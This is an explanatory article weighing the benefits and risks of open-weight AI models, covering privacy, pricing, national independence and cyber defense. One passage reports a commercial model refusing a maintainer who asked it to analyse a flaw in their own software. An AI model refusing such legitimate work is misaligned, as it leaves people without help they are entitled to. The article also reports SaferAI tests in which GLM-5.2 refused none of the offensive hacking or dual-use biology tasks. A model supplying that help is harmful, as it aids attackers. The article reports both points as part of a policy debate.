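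Privacy matters most to those who cannot safely send their data to anyone, such as hospitals and companies investigating a break-in. A closed-model provider can promise confidentiality in a contract, but the customer has to trust it to keep that promise and to resist theft and government demands.

Open-weight models also limit what closed developers can charge. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model in September 2026 was three points behind the best closed one on a general index and cost 60% as much. In its developer survey, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Any host can offer a published model, so a customer who dislikes one host's price or terms can switch to another and keep the same model. A licensing system for open weights would probably favour large companies, which can afford the legal work.

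For countries outside the United States and China, independence may be the strongest argument against restricting open-weight models. In June 2026 one US order cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's newest models. Nobody can cut off a model already running on a country's own computers. Smaller communities also need products that large companies have little reason to sell. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model and released the weights, data and code.

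Finally, open models help defenders. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteer maintainers should have advanced tools without needing permission from a few closed providers. KIberblick mentions a maintainer who asked a commercial model to analyse a flaw in their own software and was refused. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during its breach, and the company's Clem Delangue says a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more.

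Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls that overstated. He points out that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Papadatos does not oppose open weights in general, but says developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

A restriction that narrow would preserve most of the benefits. Cassava diagnosis, speech recognition for a language with few speakers and much academic research do not require a model that can build browser exploits. The benefit to defenders is harder to preserve, because they want the same abilities that make a model dangerous. The restriction could also reduce competition. Training for difficult programming also tends to improve hacking, so a limit on hacking ability might keep the best open-weight programming models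 off the market unless developers learn to separate the two skills more reliably.
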